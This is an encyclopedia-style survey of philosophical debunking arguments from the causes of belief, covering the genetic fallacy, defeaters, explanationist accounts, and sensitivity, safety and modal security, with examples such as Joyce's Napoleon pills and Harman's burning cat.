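# Debunking arguments from the causal origins of belief

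## What it is to debunk a belief by its origin

A debunking argument is an argument that a belief is unjustified, or held too confidently, because of what caused it. The cause may be upbringing, evolution, emotion, self-interest or the pressure of other people's opinions. Such arguments are older than Socrates. The Greek poet Xenophanes remarked that people give their gods human bodies because they are human, and that horses, if they could paint, would paint gods like horses. Srinivasan, in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, thinks today's arguments from evolution add little to what Xenophanes already had. Sigmund Freud traced belief in God to wishful thinking. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, lists targets including morality, mathematics, color, free will, religion and the passage of time. People also make debunking arguments in ordinary quarrels, as when one person tells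 another "you only think that because your parents did".

The philosopher Richard Joyce gives a well-known illustration in a 2006 book, which Sinclair quotes at length in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*. Joyce imagines two pills, one that makes whoever swallows it believe that Napoleon won at Waterloo and one that makes them believe that he lost. Someone who has gone through life believing that Napoleon lost then discovers that somebody once slipped them the "Napoleon lost" pill. Joyce thinks this discovery should obviously shake the belief. It is enough to "place this belief on the dubious list", even though it does not show that the belief is false (Napoleon did lose).

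Learning about the pill matters to a question about 1815 because the pill would have produced the same conviction whoever had won the battle. The conviction is therefore no evidence about the battle, and the example works because the believer has no other evidence. A person who had also read three histories of the campaign would be in a much better position, since they could go back to the histories.

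### Confidence, evidence and defeat

Belief comes in degrees. A person may be nearly certain that Napoleon lost, or may think it only slightly more likely than not, and can become less confident without giving up the belief. Roughly, a degree of confidence is justified when the person has good enough grounds for it. Justification is separate from truth. A lucky guess can be true but unjustified, and a juror with strong evidence can justifiably believe that an innocent defendant is guilty.

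Suppose that a letter in which an officer describes the French retreat convinces someone that Napoleon lost a battle. The letter is first-order evidence, meaning evidence that bears on the question itself. Philosophers call information that takes away the justification the letter gave a defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief is false, such as an army bulletin announcing a French victory. An undercutting defeater, such as proof that the letter is a forgery, removes a reason for the belief without giving any reason to think the belief false.

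Higher-order evidence is evidence about how well one has judged the evidence. If the reader remembers working through the letter after a bottle of wine, and with poor French, the letter is still as good as it was, but the reader has grounds to distrust their interpretation of it. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) describes such a case without using the term. A mathematician finishes an intricate proof of a surprising theorem and wonders whether it can be right. She reassures herself that she is nearly always right about proofs she has checked. Then someone points out that she accepted this one under great stress, with little time and a need to publish. This does not affect whether the proof is valid, but it weakens her reassurance, which rested on her record of checking proofs in her usual condition.

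Discovering that one has taken Joyce's pill works mainly as an undercutting defeater. Firm convictions about history usually come from having learned some history, and the discovery shows that this one did not. It gives no reason to think that Napoleon won. Korman's own example has the same structure. Someone reads a book about events on a distant planet and believes it, until a friend explains that the author wrote it as fiction and had no information about any distant planet. The planet may still be just as the book describes, but the reader has lost the only reason for thinking so.

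### The genetic fallacy

Anyone who concluded from the pill that Napoleon won would commit the genetic fallacy, which is to infer from a claim's origin alone that it is false or unsupported. Srinivasan credits the term to a 1934 logic textbook by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. Mortimer Adler had already criticized a popular history of philosophy for its "fallacy of genetic interpretation" in a 1926 review. Cohen and Nagel meant something narrower than people mean by the term today. They objected to writers who offered the history of a science or an institution in place of an analysis of its logical structure, and to writers who assumed that whatever is logically simplest must have come first. Later textbooks disagree about the definition. Klement shows that some apply the term to any verdict on a belief drawn from its history, favorable or not, while others apply it only to rejections.

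The fallacy ignores a distinction that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach made famous in 1938. The context of discovery is how a person arrives at an idea, and the context of justification is the case for thinking the idea correct. The favorite example comes from the chemist August Kekulé, who recalled in an 1890 speech that he had dozed by the fire, dreamed of a snake seizing its own tail, and woken with the idea that the carbon atoms of benzene form a ring. The dream was worthless as evidence about chemistry, but chemists did not rely on it. A ring of six equivalent positions implies that replacing one hydrogen atom with chlorine can give only one compound, and that replacing two can give exactly three, so chemists could test the idea by making the compounds and counting them.

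The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* traces the distinction back to the nineteenth century, when more philosophers came to hold that scientists establish a hypothesis by testing its consequences. On that view, it does not matter how they arrived at the hypothesis. Reichenbach also seems to have had a personal reason for drawing the distinction. He wrote his book in Istanbul after losing his post in Berlin, and Srinivasan reports that he apparently drew the distinction to answer the Nazis, who condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his own. If a theory's merit does not depend on who thought of it, its origin is no reason to condemn it.

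Origin alone never shows a belief to be false, because what makes a belief true or false is its content. If the cat is on the mat, then the belief that it is there is true, and Klement observes that it would be just as true if it came from an overactive imagination or a blow to the head. Moreover, most bad sources of belief are haphazard. A magic eight-ball, the toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, gives the right answer about half the time, so learning that a belief came from one is no evidence against it. (The belief may still be improbable on other grounds. Someone who expects to win the lottery because the eight-ball said so should go back to thinking that they will almost certainly lose, but that is because of the odds of the lottery.)

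Some sources are wrong more often than chance would predict. Klement calls them anti-reliable and gives the example of teenagers determined to believe the opposite of everything their parents believe. Srinivasan imagines a deity who always lies. Learning that a belief came from such a source does give us evidence that it is false. But we must also know the source's record of error, and that record is what makes the belief's origin evidence against it.

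### When the cause bears on the support

The word "merely" matters in the definition of the genetic fallacy. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, borrows an example from Larry Wright in which a driver believes that the car needs servicing because it is making a clunking noise. The noise is both the cause of the belief and the driver's reason for it. If the noise turns out to come from a bottle rolling around in the trunk, that fact about the belief's origin is clearly relevant. Ward holds that a belief's causal history counts when one can establish independently that it plays a role in the belief's justification.

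Klement gives a political example in which the same fact is irrelevant to whether a claim is true but relevant to one person's reason for believing it. A politician takes a position on gun control only because a study showed that voters would not elect her otherwise. It would be fallacious to conclude from this that her position is wrong. But suppose a voter shares the position only because she holds it, and assumes she has studied the issue. If he learns her motive, he loses his reason for the belief, because her view reflected research on voters rather than research on guns.

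"The cause" of a belief can mean several things. The philosopher Roger White (2010) separated the reasons that justify a belief from the wider causes that lead a person to have it. A juror believes that a defendant is guilty because of fingerprints and eyewitnesses. She also believes it because a clerk happened to draw her name for the jury. Without the draw she would have no opinion on the case, but this does not weaken the evidence. Egeland (2022), in *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation*, makes a similar point about a person who would have thought the earth was flat if flat-earthers had raised them. This does not undermine their actual belief that it is round. It is harder to tell whether a wider cause undermines a belief when that cause may also have affected how good the reasons seem, as in the philosopher G. A. Cohen's suspicion that he accepted a doctrine partly because he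 had studied at Oxford.

White also distinguishes undermining debunkers from blocking debunkers. An undermining debunker is a discovery about a belief's origin that removes justification the belief had. A blocking debunker is a cause that kept the belief from ever being justified, whether or not anyone knew about it. Korman's reader had some justification for trusting the book, assuming nothing about it looked like fiction, so the friend's news undermines the belief. A gambler who feels sure a horse will win because he badly wants it to never had any justification, and finding out about the wish only reveals this.

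Which description fits Joyce's pill depends on what justification is. According to reliabilists, whose view Klement sets out, a belief is justified only if it results from a process that produces true beliefs far more often than false ones. On that view, the pill blocked justification from the start. Someone who thinks that justification depends on how things look to the believer can say that the belief was justified until the believer found out about the pill. If the pill only undermines justification, people who took it and never heard about it can justifiably keep their belief, and Korman notes that debunkers may want to restrict their conclusions to people who have met the argument.

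In White's remaining case, thinking about a belief's origin only prompts a person to re-examine their reasons. A man notices that he thinks well of a diet because all his friends are on it. He goes over his reasons and finds two anecdotes and a magazine article. His confidence rightly drops because this evidence is weak. It was weak before he thought about his friends, and a stranger who knew nothing about them could have told him so. Thinking about the origin was useful, but it did not debunk the belief, because the fact about origin is not part of the final case against it.

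### The form of the argument

When a fact about origin does have a place in that case, the argument has three parts:

1. The belief came about in a certain way.
2. If a belief came about in that way, then it is unjustified, or the person holds it too confidently.
3. So the belief is unjustified, or the person holds it too confidently.

The first line is the origin premise and the second is the linking premise. The conclusion concerns justification. Joyce calls this "justification debunking", and Sinclair contrasts it with "truth debunking", which aims to show that the beliefs are false and so needs some further argument. Korman adds that debunking can help such an argument. For example, if someone denies that objects have colors, the natural reply is that things look colored, and discrediting color experience removes that reply.

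Korman also describes a conditional version of the argument, aimed at a theory. Platonists in the philosophy of mathematics hold that numbers are abstract objects, which cause nothing, so they seem bound to admit that numbers had no part in producing their beliefs about numbers. A critic can make this argument while remaining sure that two and two make four, because the critic wants Platonists to give up their theory and keep the arithmetic.

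The origin premise can fail when an argument explains why people have a capacity to form beliefs of some kind but not why they hold any particular one. Sinclair finds this gap in evolutionary arguments about morality. Joyce replies by imagining a different pill, which makes a person form beliefs about Napoleon in general, while random triggers in the surroundings determine which ones. Those beliefs would also be dubious, and the reason would be that the triggers have nothing to do with Napoleon. If one of the triggers were reading a good biography of him, the case would look quite different. The debunker therefore has to address everything that shaped the belief, including whatever happened after the person took the pill.

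Still, most of the dispute is about the linking premise. Hardly anyone objects to it in the pill case, which makes the case persuasive but leaves open what other suspicious origins have in common with the pill. Egeland points out that debunkers face an awkward choice. A debunker who says only that the belief came from an "epistemically defective" method has a valid argument, but hasn't explained what the defect is. Once the debunker specifies the defect, the argument faces counterexamples.

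Joyce's general principle is that a belief loses its justification when we discover a complete and well-supported explanation of why we hold it that nowhere presupposes its truth. Egeland reports two objections from the philosopher Shaun Nichols. First, suppose someone believes that they will go to work at eight tomorrow. Their present intentions and expectations fully explain the belief without assuming that they will get there, yet the belief is reasonable. Second, Antoine Lavoisier believed that heat was a fluid called caloric. There is no caloric, so no correct explanation of his belief can presuppose its truth. By Joyce's principle that is enough to debunk the belief, but Lavoisier could have had good evidence for caloric and been justified in believing in it.

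The missing link might instead be that the person would have held the belief even if it had been false, that they could easily have gone wrong in forming it, or that it could have been true only by luck. Egeland doubts that any single condition will cover every good debunking argument, and thinks that each argument succeeds or fails on its particular account of where the belief came from.

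## Whether the facts help explain the belief

In Joyce's example, nothing that happened at Waterloo helped produce the belief about Waterloo. Perhaps that is what is wrong with this belief and every other debunked belief. According to explanationism, we debunk a belief when we learn that it lacks the right explanatory connection to the facts. Explanationists disagree about what the right connection is.

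### A proton and a burning cat

Much of the modern discussion goes back to two works from the 1970s. In *The Nature of Morality* (1977), the philosopher Gilbert Harman compared a scientific observation with a moral one. A physicist sees a trail in a cloud chamber, a container of vapor that shows the paths of charged particles, and thinks, "There goes a proton." A passerby sees children setting fire to a cat and immediately thinks that they are doing something wrong. The proton helps explain the physicist's thought because it made the trail she saw. But we can seemingly explain the passerby's thought by what the children did and the moral outlook the passerby already had, without the further claim that burning cats really is wrong.

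Korman, in *Debunking Arguments in Metaethics and Metaphysics*, turns the cat case into a debunking argument. If moral facts do not explain our moral reactions, and our reactions do not make the moral facts what they are, then it would take a massive coincidence for the two to match. We have no reason to think such a coincidence happened, so we should stop trusting the reactions. Some philosophers reply that moral facts do explain our reactions. They hold that the wrongness of an act consists in some natural fact about it, such as the suffering it causes, and the cat's suffering clearly helps explain the reaction.

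Paul Benacerraf had raised a related problem about mathematics in 1973. We seem to understand "there are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17" in the same way as "there are at least three large cities older than New York". If the second sentence is about objects, so is the first. But Benacerraf thought that we can know about something only if it stands in a causal relation to us, and numbers are abstract and cause nothing. Few philosophers now accept such a strict condition on knowledge. Hartry Field argued that the problem remains without it, because it is hard to give any account of our mathematical beliefs "that doesn't make the correctness of the beliefs a huge coincidence".

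### Two conclusions from dispensability

A fact is explanatorily dispensable if the best explanation of our observations can leave it out. In *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality*, Clarke-Doane argues that philosophers have confused two conclusions one might draw from a fact's being dispensable.

One might conclude that there is no reason to posit the fact at all. W. V. O. Quine thought that we accept atoms because they simplify our theory of experience, and numbers because science cannot do without them. If Harman is right, someone who believes in things only on such grounds has no grounds for believing in moral facts. Dispensability would then be what White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, calls a blocking debunker, since moral beliefs would never have been justified in the first place. But debunkers mainly target moral realists, who think that some moral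 truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes. Clarke-Doane points out that many of these realists already agree with Harman about explanation, and so must already reject Quine's standard. A further problem with the standard is that it forced Quine to dismiss the higher reaches of set theory, which science does not use, as "mathematical recreation".

The other conclusion is that we should stop trusting the belief. The debunker can grant that people start out with some right to their moral beliefs, whether or not moral facts explain anything. But learning what produced those beliefs, and seeing that only luck could have made them accurate, would give people an undercutting defeater.

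Mathematics shows that a fact can help explain a belief without giving the believer any assurance that the belief is accurate. Mark Steiner observed in 1973 that any scientific theory that explains why we believe the axioms of arithmetic will itself contain arithmetic. By Quine's standard, then, arithmetic is very well supported. But this does not explain how people's beliefs came to match the truth about abstract objects, which is what Benacerraf and Field wanted to know. Clarke-Doane thinks that Steiner's observation leaves the match "totally mysterious".

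### The naive principle

Korman and Locke (2021), in *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat*, begin with a principle they label naive: if a person is not entitled to believe that a fact helps explain her belief in it, she has a defeater for that belief. She is entitled to believe something if it is rational for her to believe it. The principle concerns what she may reasonably think about the connection, so her belief is not defeated if the connection is missing but she has no reason to suspect this, or if she doubts the connection without grounds.

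Bourget and Mendelovici (2023), in *Debunking Debunking*, give a case that the naive principle handles well. Carlos learns that Bob got an A in Alice's class and concludes that Bob is a good student. He then finds out that Alice gives every student an A. Bob's ability, if he has any, did not contribute to his grade, so it did not contribute to Carlos's belief. Carlos has lost his reason for thinking that Bob is a good student, though Bob may well be one.

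By comparison, someone might read in a book that David Hume was born in 1711 and believe it. In one sense, we can explain this belief without mentioning Hume's birth, because the reader saw the date and trusted the book. But we can also ask why the book gave that date. Hume gave it in a short autobiography, biographers repeated it, and the book's author presumably took it from one of them. The chain starts with the birth itself, so the naive principle does not count against the belief, provided that we trace the explanation back far enough. Similarly, even when we can explain a belief by describing what happened in the believer's brain, the facts may be part of the explanation further back.

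It is enough for the reader to reasonably assume that there is a chain, without knowing all of it. In Korman and Locke's main example, Nysha believes that there are monarch butterflies in Namibia because a book says so. Like the reader of the book about a distant planet, she then learns that the author made it up, so she is no longer entitled to assume that there is a chain.

Beliefs about the future are a problem for the naive principle, as Nichols's example of going to work tomorrow was for Joyce's. Sonny believes that the sun will rise tomorrow, but he knows that tomorrow's sunrise cannot help explain a belief he has today, so the naive principle implies that he should give up the belief. Korman notes that a debunker could accept this result, and that Hume's problem about induction depended on a missing connection of this sort. But an argument that discredits moral beliefs and beliefs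 about tomorrow's sunrise alike gives no special reason to worry about morality.

### Repairing the principle

The available repairs keep the demand for an explanatory connection but allow something other than the fact itself to supply it. Korman and Locke had earlier proposed that other facts from the same domain could supply it. Past sunrises are in the same domain as tomorrow's, and they help explain why Sonny expects another. However, any fact belongs to many domains, and Killoren (2021) shows in *An Occasionalist Response to Korman and Locke* that one can read the proposal in two ways. If every domain must contribute to the explanation, Sonny's belief again fails to meet the demand, because it is also about tomorrow, and no fact about tomorrow explains it.

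If it is enough for a fact from one relevant domain to help explain the belief, the requirement is too weak. Barker (2023), in *Genealogical Defeat and Ontological Sparsity*, imagines seeming to remember eating durian for breakfast, and then learning from a friend that the memory came from a drug that makes people vividly recall eating unusual fruit. The belief is about Barker, and so is the fact that Barker took the drug. So a fact from one relevant domain explains the belief, but Barker should still give it up.

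Another repair allows the fact and the belief to have a common explanation. The earlier positions and movements of the earth and the sun explain both tomorrow's sunrise and the past sunrises that led Sonny to expect it. Some philosophers defend moral beliefs in a similar way. But common explanations are too easy to find, since the Big Bang helps explain both Nysha's belief and whatever butterflies there are in Namibia.

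Korman and Locke use another cloud chamber example to show that excluding such remote explanations would not be enough. Whenever Jack hears that a proton has gone through a cloud chamber, he automatically believes that a streak has appeared there. A reliable source tells him about a proton, and he forms the belief without looking. He then learns that a neuroscientist implanted this habit in him, knowing nothing about physics and just liking the sound of the words "proton" and "streak". The proton explains the streak and helps explain Jack's belief in it, but what he has learned about the habit's origin clearly defeats the belief.

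Korman and Locke therefore ask whether the facts that explain a belief support it. Past sunrises support the belief that the sun will rise again, by ordinary induction. The proton supports the belief in a streak only together with the claim that protons leave streaks. Support also depends on what else the person ought to believe. If all past ravens have been black, that supports the prediction that the next one will be, but not for someone who knows that the next raven will come from an experiment on the genes for its color. Similarly, Nysha's good experience with nonfiction supports what her book says about butterflies only until she learns that the author made it up.

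The support test still fails in one case. Sonya is in a lit room and does not know whether the light comes from overhead lights or through a skylight. She sees a wall switch labeled "lights" in the "on" position and another labeled "skylight" in the "closed" position, so she concludes that the lights are on. Then she learns that the switches control a different room. She should give up her belief, but by the support test she can keep it. As long as she thinks that the lights are on, she will also think that they enabled her to see the switches and so help explain her belief. And the fact that the lights are on guarantees that her belief is true, whatever else she learns.

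Sonya's mistake was to base her belief on the position of the switch, when the light only allowed her to see the switch. Korman and Locke therefore limit the test to explanatory facts that the person treats as reasons. A person can do this unconsciously. For example, someone reviewing job applications may treat a foreign-sounding name as a reason to reject an applicant without ever having thought about the name. On the amended test, a person has a defeater if she is not entitled to believe that these facts support her belief, given everything else she ought to believe. This gives the right answer about Sonya, Carlos, Nysha, Jack and Sonny.

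At this point the view relies little on explanation. Korman and Locke suspect that they could stop mentioning it and require only that a person's reasons support her belief. They would still call the result explanationism, because they think that a person can treat a fact as a reason only if it helps explain the belief. Suppose that Edmund's mother has a hunch that last night was warm, but lies and tells him it was freezing, which happens to be true. Edmund concludes that there is ice on the pond, but he is not responding to the cold, because it had nothing to do with what his mother told him. Learning where a belief came from can therefore show a person that her reasons are poor, or that a fact she thought she was responding to was not one of her reasons.

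Barker objects that the test takes for granted what it should explain. One of the things a person ought to believe may be that the origin of her belief has given her a defeater, which is what the test was supposed to settle. Barker would instead ask whether the belief has an explanatory connection to whatever makes it true. But tomorrow's sunrise is presumably what makes it true that the sun will rise tomorrow, so this seems to bring back the original problem. Korman and Locke anticipate a similar complaint, and reply that it would be surprising if defeat did not depend on which facts support which beliefs. That is a reasonable answer, but it gives debunkers less than they might have hoped for. Although everyone agrees about what a switch in another room supports, people who disagree about morality or religion often also disagree about what counts as support.

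### Gala apples

Bourget and Mendelovici think that no repair of this kind can succeed, because a belief can have excellent support that plays no part in explaining it. In their example, a random cosmic event causes Gabby to believe that ripe Gala apples are red when she is a child and has never seen or heard of them. The event also fixes the belief, so that nothing she later sees or thinks can strengthen or weaken it. Gabby grows up, sees plenty of ripe Gala apples, which are red, and eventually learns about the cosmic event. She has as much evidence about the apples as anyone else, so they conclude that her belief is still in good standing. But the apples do not explain why she holds it, and the cosmic event has nothing to do with apples. All the explanationist principles above therefore imply that she has a defeater.

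Bourget and Mendelovici also give a more realistic case. Wilma has an innate belief that parents ought to care for their children, and her upbringing makes it unshakable. In a philosophy course she meets what she considers a very strong argument for this belief. She later learns that natural selection produced the belief without any influence from moral facts. The argument doesn't affect her conviction, but Bourget and Mendelovici think it justifies her conviction anyway.

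An explanationist could apply the test to each justification separately. The news about the cosmic event would then discredit any initial justification for Gabby's conviction, but not the evidence of the apples. Bourget and Mendelovici accept that this deals with the original case, but they add a step in which Gabby uses her fixed belief that the apples are red to infer that they are not blue. The cosmic event explains why she has this reason, so the revised test discredits the inference, although it looks perfectly good.

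Another of their cases is less damaging. Sophisticated arguments have convinced Frankie that physical objects never cause experiences and that his experiences match his surroundings by luck. He has an experience of a red square and concludes that there is a red square in front of him. He thinks nothing explains why he has the experience, so testing his justification separately again gives the wrong result. Korman and Locke's amended test seems to do better, because Frankie can treat the experience as his reason, and it supports his belief as long as he is entitled to think that such experiences reliably accompany red squares.

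### Having a reason and believing for that reason

A qualification in Korman and Locke's paper suggests another answer to the Gala apples case. They say that a defeater counts against a belief given its current grounds, and that a person with other good grounds may be able to go on believing. So it matters whether the apples are among the grounds of Gabby's belief or just evidence she has.

Propositional justification is the justification a person has available for a claim. Doxastic justification belongs to the belief itself, and McAllister (2026) explains in *Phenomenal Explanationism and Doxastic Justification* that a belief has it only if the person bases the belief on the available justification in the right way. *Basing as Conjuring* (2015) illustrates the difference with So-Hyun, who believes that the dog in front of her is a Chinese Crested. She recalls that dogs that look like this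 one usually are Chinese Cresteds, and Adede has also told her that it is one, but she believes it only because of how the dog looks. If she learns that Chinese Cresteds do not usually look like that, her belief loses its doxastic justification even though she could still rely on Adede's word, because she had not based her belief on it.

Unlike So-Hyun, Gabby cannot switch to her better reason. An explanationist can therefore say that she has ample justification for believing that the apples are red, but that her belief is not justified, because the apples are not why she holds it. On this view, Bourget and Mendelovici mistake the quality of her evidence for the quality of her belief. The same reply covers her inference that the apples are not blue, since an unjustified belief cannot justify another. Bourget and Mendelovici reject this reply about the inference because they hold that Gabby's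 experiences do justify her fixed belief, but the explanationist denies that they do.

The reply assumes that a justified belief must be based on a good reason. Many epistemologists accept this, but *Does Doxastic Justification Have a Basing Requirement?* argues that there is virtually no reason to, while granting that knowledge must be based on a good reason. The reply also assumes that a person bases a belief on a reason only if the reason helps to produce or sustain the belief. In 1971 the philosopher Keith Lehrer described a lawyer who becomes convinced by tarot cards that a client is innocent. The lawyer then finds a sound argument for the client's innocence, but the argument does nothing to sustain the conviction. Lehrer thought that the lawyer still knows the client is innocent. If appreciating good evidence is enough for basing a belief on it, then Gabby's belief is based on the apples,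 and the objection to explanationism stands.

If basing does require this kind of influence, the explanationist can say that Gabby's belief is defective. But that defect doesn't affect how confident she should be that ripe Gala apples are red. She should be very confident, because she has seen so many of them. If she dropped the belief, her evidence would give her reason to adopt it again. A debunker who wants to lower people's confidence therefore has to deal with all their evidence, including evidence that played no part in forming or sustaining the belief. Bourget and Mendelovici test the evidence directly, by checking whether a reason is more likely to be true if the belief is true than if it is false.

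Wilma's position is less secure than Gabby's. Gabby's beliefs about apples presumably don't affect how apples look to her. But Wilma was already unable to doubt the conclusion of the philosophical argument when she judged the argument to be very strong, and she might have been just as impressed by a bad argument.

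## Whether the belief would have been held anyway

Someone who swallowed Joyce's pill would have held the resulting belief about the battle whatever the facts were. Explanationists think the problem is that the belief has no connection to the battle. But perhaps the problem is that the person would have held the belief even if it were false, or could easily have ended up with a false one.

A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false, and safe if the person could not easily have been wrong in forming it. A belief can be safe without being sensitive. Suppose a culprit secretly gives someone a pill that makes them believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo, and has no other kind of pill to give. Suppose also that Napoleon was so badly outnumbered that he had almost no chance of winning. The victim's belief is safe, because neither the pill nor the outcome of the battle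 could easily have been different. But it is not sensitive, because the pill would have caused the same belief if Napoleon had won. If the culprit also had a "Napoleon won" pill and chose between the two by tossing a coin, the belief would not be safe either.

Both tests have to hold fixed how the person formed the belief. Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019), in *Modal Security*, explain why with an example from Robert Nozick, who made sensitivity a condition of knowledge in 1981. A grandmother sees that her grandson looks well and concludes that he is well. If he had been ill, his parents would have kept him away and told her that he was fine, so she would have believed it anyway. Yet she surely knows that he is well, because she can see him. We should instead ask what she would have believed if he had been ill and she had looked at him.

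Safety also has to cover similar questions. Suppose a diner works out tips with a bad rule that happens to give the right answer, $2.00, for 20 percent of $9.98. The rule will always give that answer for that bill, but the diner's belief is unsafe because the diner could easily have used the rule on a slightly different bill and gotten a wrong answer.

### Justified beliefs that are not sensitive

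A justified belief need not be sensitive, because no false belief is sensitive and some false beliefs are justified. When a claim is actually false, what a person would have believed if it had been false is simply what she does believe. A juror who believes, on strong evidence, that an innocent defendant is guilty has a justified belief that is insensitive. Her belief is also unsafe, since someone who is wrong could easily have been wrong.

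A debunker might answer that insensitivity removes the justification only when the believer finds out about it. The juror does not know that the defendant is innocent, so she has not found out that her belief is insensitive. White has two arguments that also count against this version, because in both the believer can see that the belief is insensitive.

In one argument, Ann has read several histories and justifiably believes that Napoleon lost. She can infer that either Napoleon lost or she does not believe that he lost, so she is justified in believing this "or" claim too. The claim would be false only if both parts of it were false, which would mean that Napoleon had won and Ann believed that he had lost. But in that situation she would draw the same inference and still believe the claim. Her belief in it is therefore insensitive, and she can work this out for herself. If this were a reason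 to give up the "or" claim, she would also have to give up her belief that Napoleon lost, which implies it. The same argument works for any belief, so she would have to give up all her beliefs.

In *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, Korman and Locke (2020) take a more natural example of the same kind from Jonathan Vogel. Someone sees that Omar has new shoes and infers that they are not mistaken in believing this. If they had been mistaken, they would still have thought that they weren't. A defender of sensitivity could say that knowing a belief is insensitive undermines it only when the belief also lacks an explanatory connection to the facts. Korman and Locke reply that the missing connection would then be what undermines it.

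In White's other argument, a jury hears fingerprint and eyewitness evidence against a defendant. The defense suggests that conspirators framed him by planting the fingerprints and bribing the witnesses. The jurors cannot convict without rejecting this theory, but it predicts exactly the evidence they have heard. If it had been true, they would have heard the same evidence and still rejected it, so their belief that there was no such conspiracy is insensitive. If insensitivity obliged them to suspend judgment, the defense could prevent any conviction by proposing a conspiracy that would have produced the same evidence.

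The jurors can reasonably reject the theory because such conspiracies are rare and there is no evidence of one here. Their belief that the defendant is guilty may well be sensitive, since if he had been innocent, nobody would most likely have framed him and there would have been no fingerprints. A sensitivity requirement would therefore let them believe that he is guilty but forbid them to believe that he is not the innocent victim of a conspiracy.

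### Truths that could not have been false

It is much harder to say what would have happened if one and one had not made two than to imagine Napoleon winning at Waterloo. On the standard account, from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A had been the case, B would have been" is true when B holds in the possible situations most like ours in which A holds. If A is impossible, there are no such situations to count against the conditional, so it is trivially true. Korman explains that any belief in a necessary truth therefore counts as sensitive.

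This makes sensitivity a poor test of mathematical beliefs. In an example from Korman and Locke, Lois has a powerful intuition that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. She then sees a video of a hypnotist tossing a coin to decide whether she would believe or reject the conjecture, and then giving her the intuition. Lois could reason that the conjecture is true, so it is necessarily true, so her belief in it is sensitive. That reasoning clearly does nothing to support her belief. Safety is a better test here, because the coin could easily have landed the other way and led her to reject the conjecture.

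One could insist that "if it had been false" is meaningful even for necessary truths, and that people would have believed the same things about them whatever the truth had been. Clarke-Doane and Baras think this reasoning would discredit far too many beliefs. For example, if different principles had connected the physical states of our brains with our conscious experiences, we would apparently have had the same beliefs about those principles.

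The problem extends to basic moral principles. Most philosophers think that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. Clarke-Doane and Baras infer that there are necessary truths linking nonmoral features to moral ones, perhaps including that it is wrong to inflict gratuitous harm. But particular moral facts, such as the wrongness of what the children did to Harman's cat, are contingent. The passerby's belief about the cat seems to be sensitive. As Korman explains, if the children had not been doing anything wrong, they would have been doing something innocent, such as racing their bikes, and the passerby would not have objected.

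Joyce argues that natural selection would have led people to make moral judgments even if there had been no moral truths at all. But Clarke-Doane and Baras, following Nozick, point out that the same problem arises for beliefs about ordinary objects. If there had been no physical objects, only a perfect illusion of them, people would still have believed that they had hands.

Basic moral and mathematical beliefs seem safe. One and one make two in every possible situation, and simple arithmetic is so useful that people could not easily have evolved to believe otherwise. Korman and Locke set out similar reasoning about the belief that it is good to feed one's children. Feeding children could not easily have failed to keep them alive, so it could not easily have failed to be good. Natural selection favors parents who believe that it is good, so people could not easily have believed otherwise.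 The belief therefore seems safe. A debunker who says that evolution was bound to give us our moral beliefs helps to show that they are safe.

The reasoning assumes that it is good to keep children alive, which is the sort of claim the debunker questions. Korman and Locke object that the person may already have a defeater for this moral belief, in which case she cannot use the belief to vindicate itself. They do not object that the reasoning begs the question, since people rely on perception and memory without independent proof that either is reliable. If we could never use a belief that someone had challenged, a skeptic could take away all our beliefs by challenging them.

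### Modal security

Clarke-Doane and Baras defend modal security, the thesis that if evidence undermines a belief, rather than rebutting it, then the evidence gives us reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe. White's arguments do not refute this thesis, because it does not say that every such doubt undermines a belief. Clarke-Doane and Baras accept that some do not. In their example, a mad scientist rolled a die, planning to put someone's brain in a vat unless it landed on six, which it did. The person could easily have been wrong about having hands, but learning this is no reason for them to doubt that they have hands.

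The case for modal security is that undermining evidence does not show a belief to be false, so it must reveal some other important fault, most obviously a lack of safety or sensitivity. This fits familiar examples, such as Joyce's pills, where the belief is unsafe if a coin toss decided which pill was given, and insensitive if the culprit had only one kind of pill.

If the thesis is true, it seems to block any direct argument from Harman's claim about explanation to the conclusion that we should give up our moral beliefs. Even if moral facts do not help explain those beliefs, this gives us no reason to think the basic moral truths could easily have been different or that we could easily have believed something else. Benacerraf and Field's challenge to mathematics fails for the same reason.

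Critics have therefore looked for a belief in a necessary truth that comes from a source that could not easily have given a different answer. In one example, Jan uses a computer to find out which numbers are prime, then learns that it has been stuck on "prime" for the last ten numbers. All ten are in fact prime, and necessarily so. The stuck computer could not have given another answer either, but Jan should stop trusting it. Clarke-Doane and Baras reply that his beliefs are unsafe because he could easily have typed in a number that was not prime.

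To avoid this reply, David Faraci proposed a random number generator that produces the same primes in every possible situation. Clarke-Doane and Baras answer that a generator that could not have produced anything else is not random. Bogardus and Perrin (2020), in *Knowledge is Believing Something Because It's True*, reject modal security but agree on this point. If the device is random, it could easily have given a wrong answer, but if it reliably produces primes, learning about it should not undermine the belief.

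Korman and Locke give a less exotic case. Fred believes Fermat's Last Theorem because he remembers a mathematician telling him that it has a proof. He then learns that his informant belonged to the Fermat Society, a group of Fermat's descendants who have no idea whether there is a proof but hope to profit from the theorem's fame. They chose Fred because he likes to impress people with mathematical trivia, and they always persuade the people they choose. Fred should give up his belief, even though the theorem could not have been false and the society would not have told him anything else.

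Whether Fred's belief is safe depends on how we describe his method. It is unsafe if his method is believing people who don't know what they are talking about, since that often leads to false beliefs about similar questions, but safe if his method is believing the Fermat Society about Fermat's Last Theorem, which never does. Clarke-Doane and Baras admit that they have no principled way to choose between such descriptions, and say that most theories of knowledge face the same difficulty. They add that Harman's claim gives no reason to doubt the safety of moral beliefs however we describe the method. But if we may choose the description that makes Fred's belief unsafe because we can already see that he should give it up, then our judgment that he should give it up doesn't depend on safety.

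Bogardus and Perrin describe a case in which a person already knows that her belief is unsafe. Smith looks at an extremely accurate atomic clock and sees that it is 8:22. A radioactive isotope that someone left nearby could decay at any moment and freeze the display at 8:22, but it has not decayed yet. If she had looked a little earlier or later, she might well have seen a frozen clock, so her belief is neither safe nor sensitive. Bogardus and Perrin think that she still knows the time, because the clock is working.

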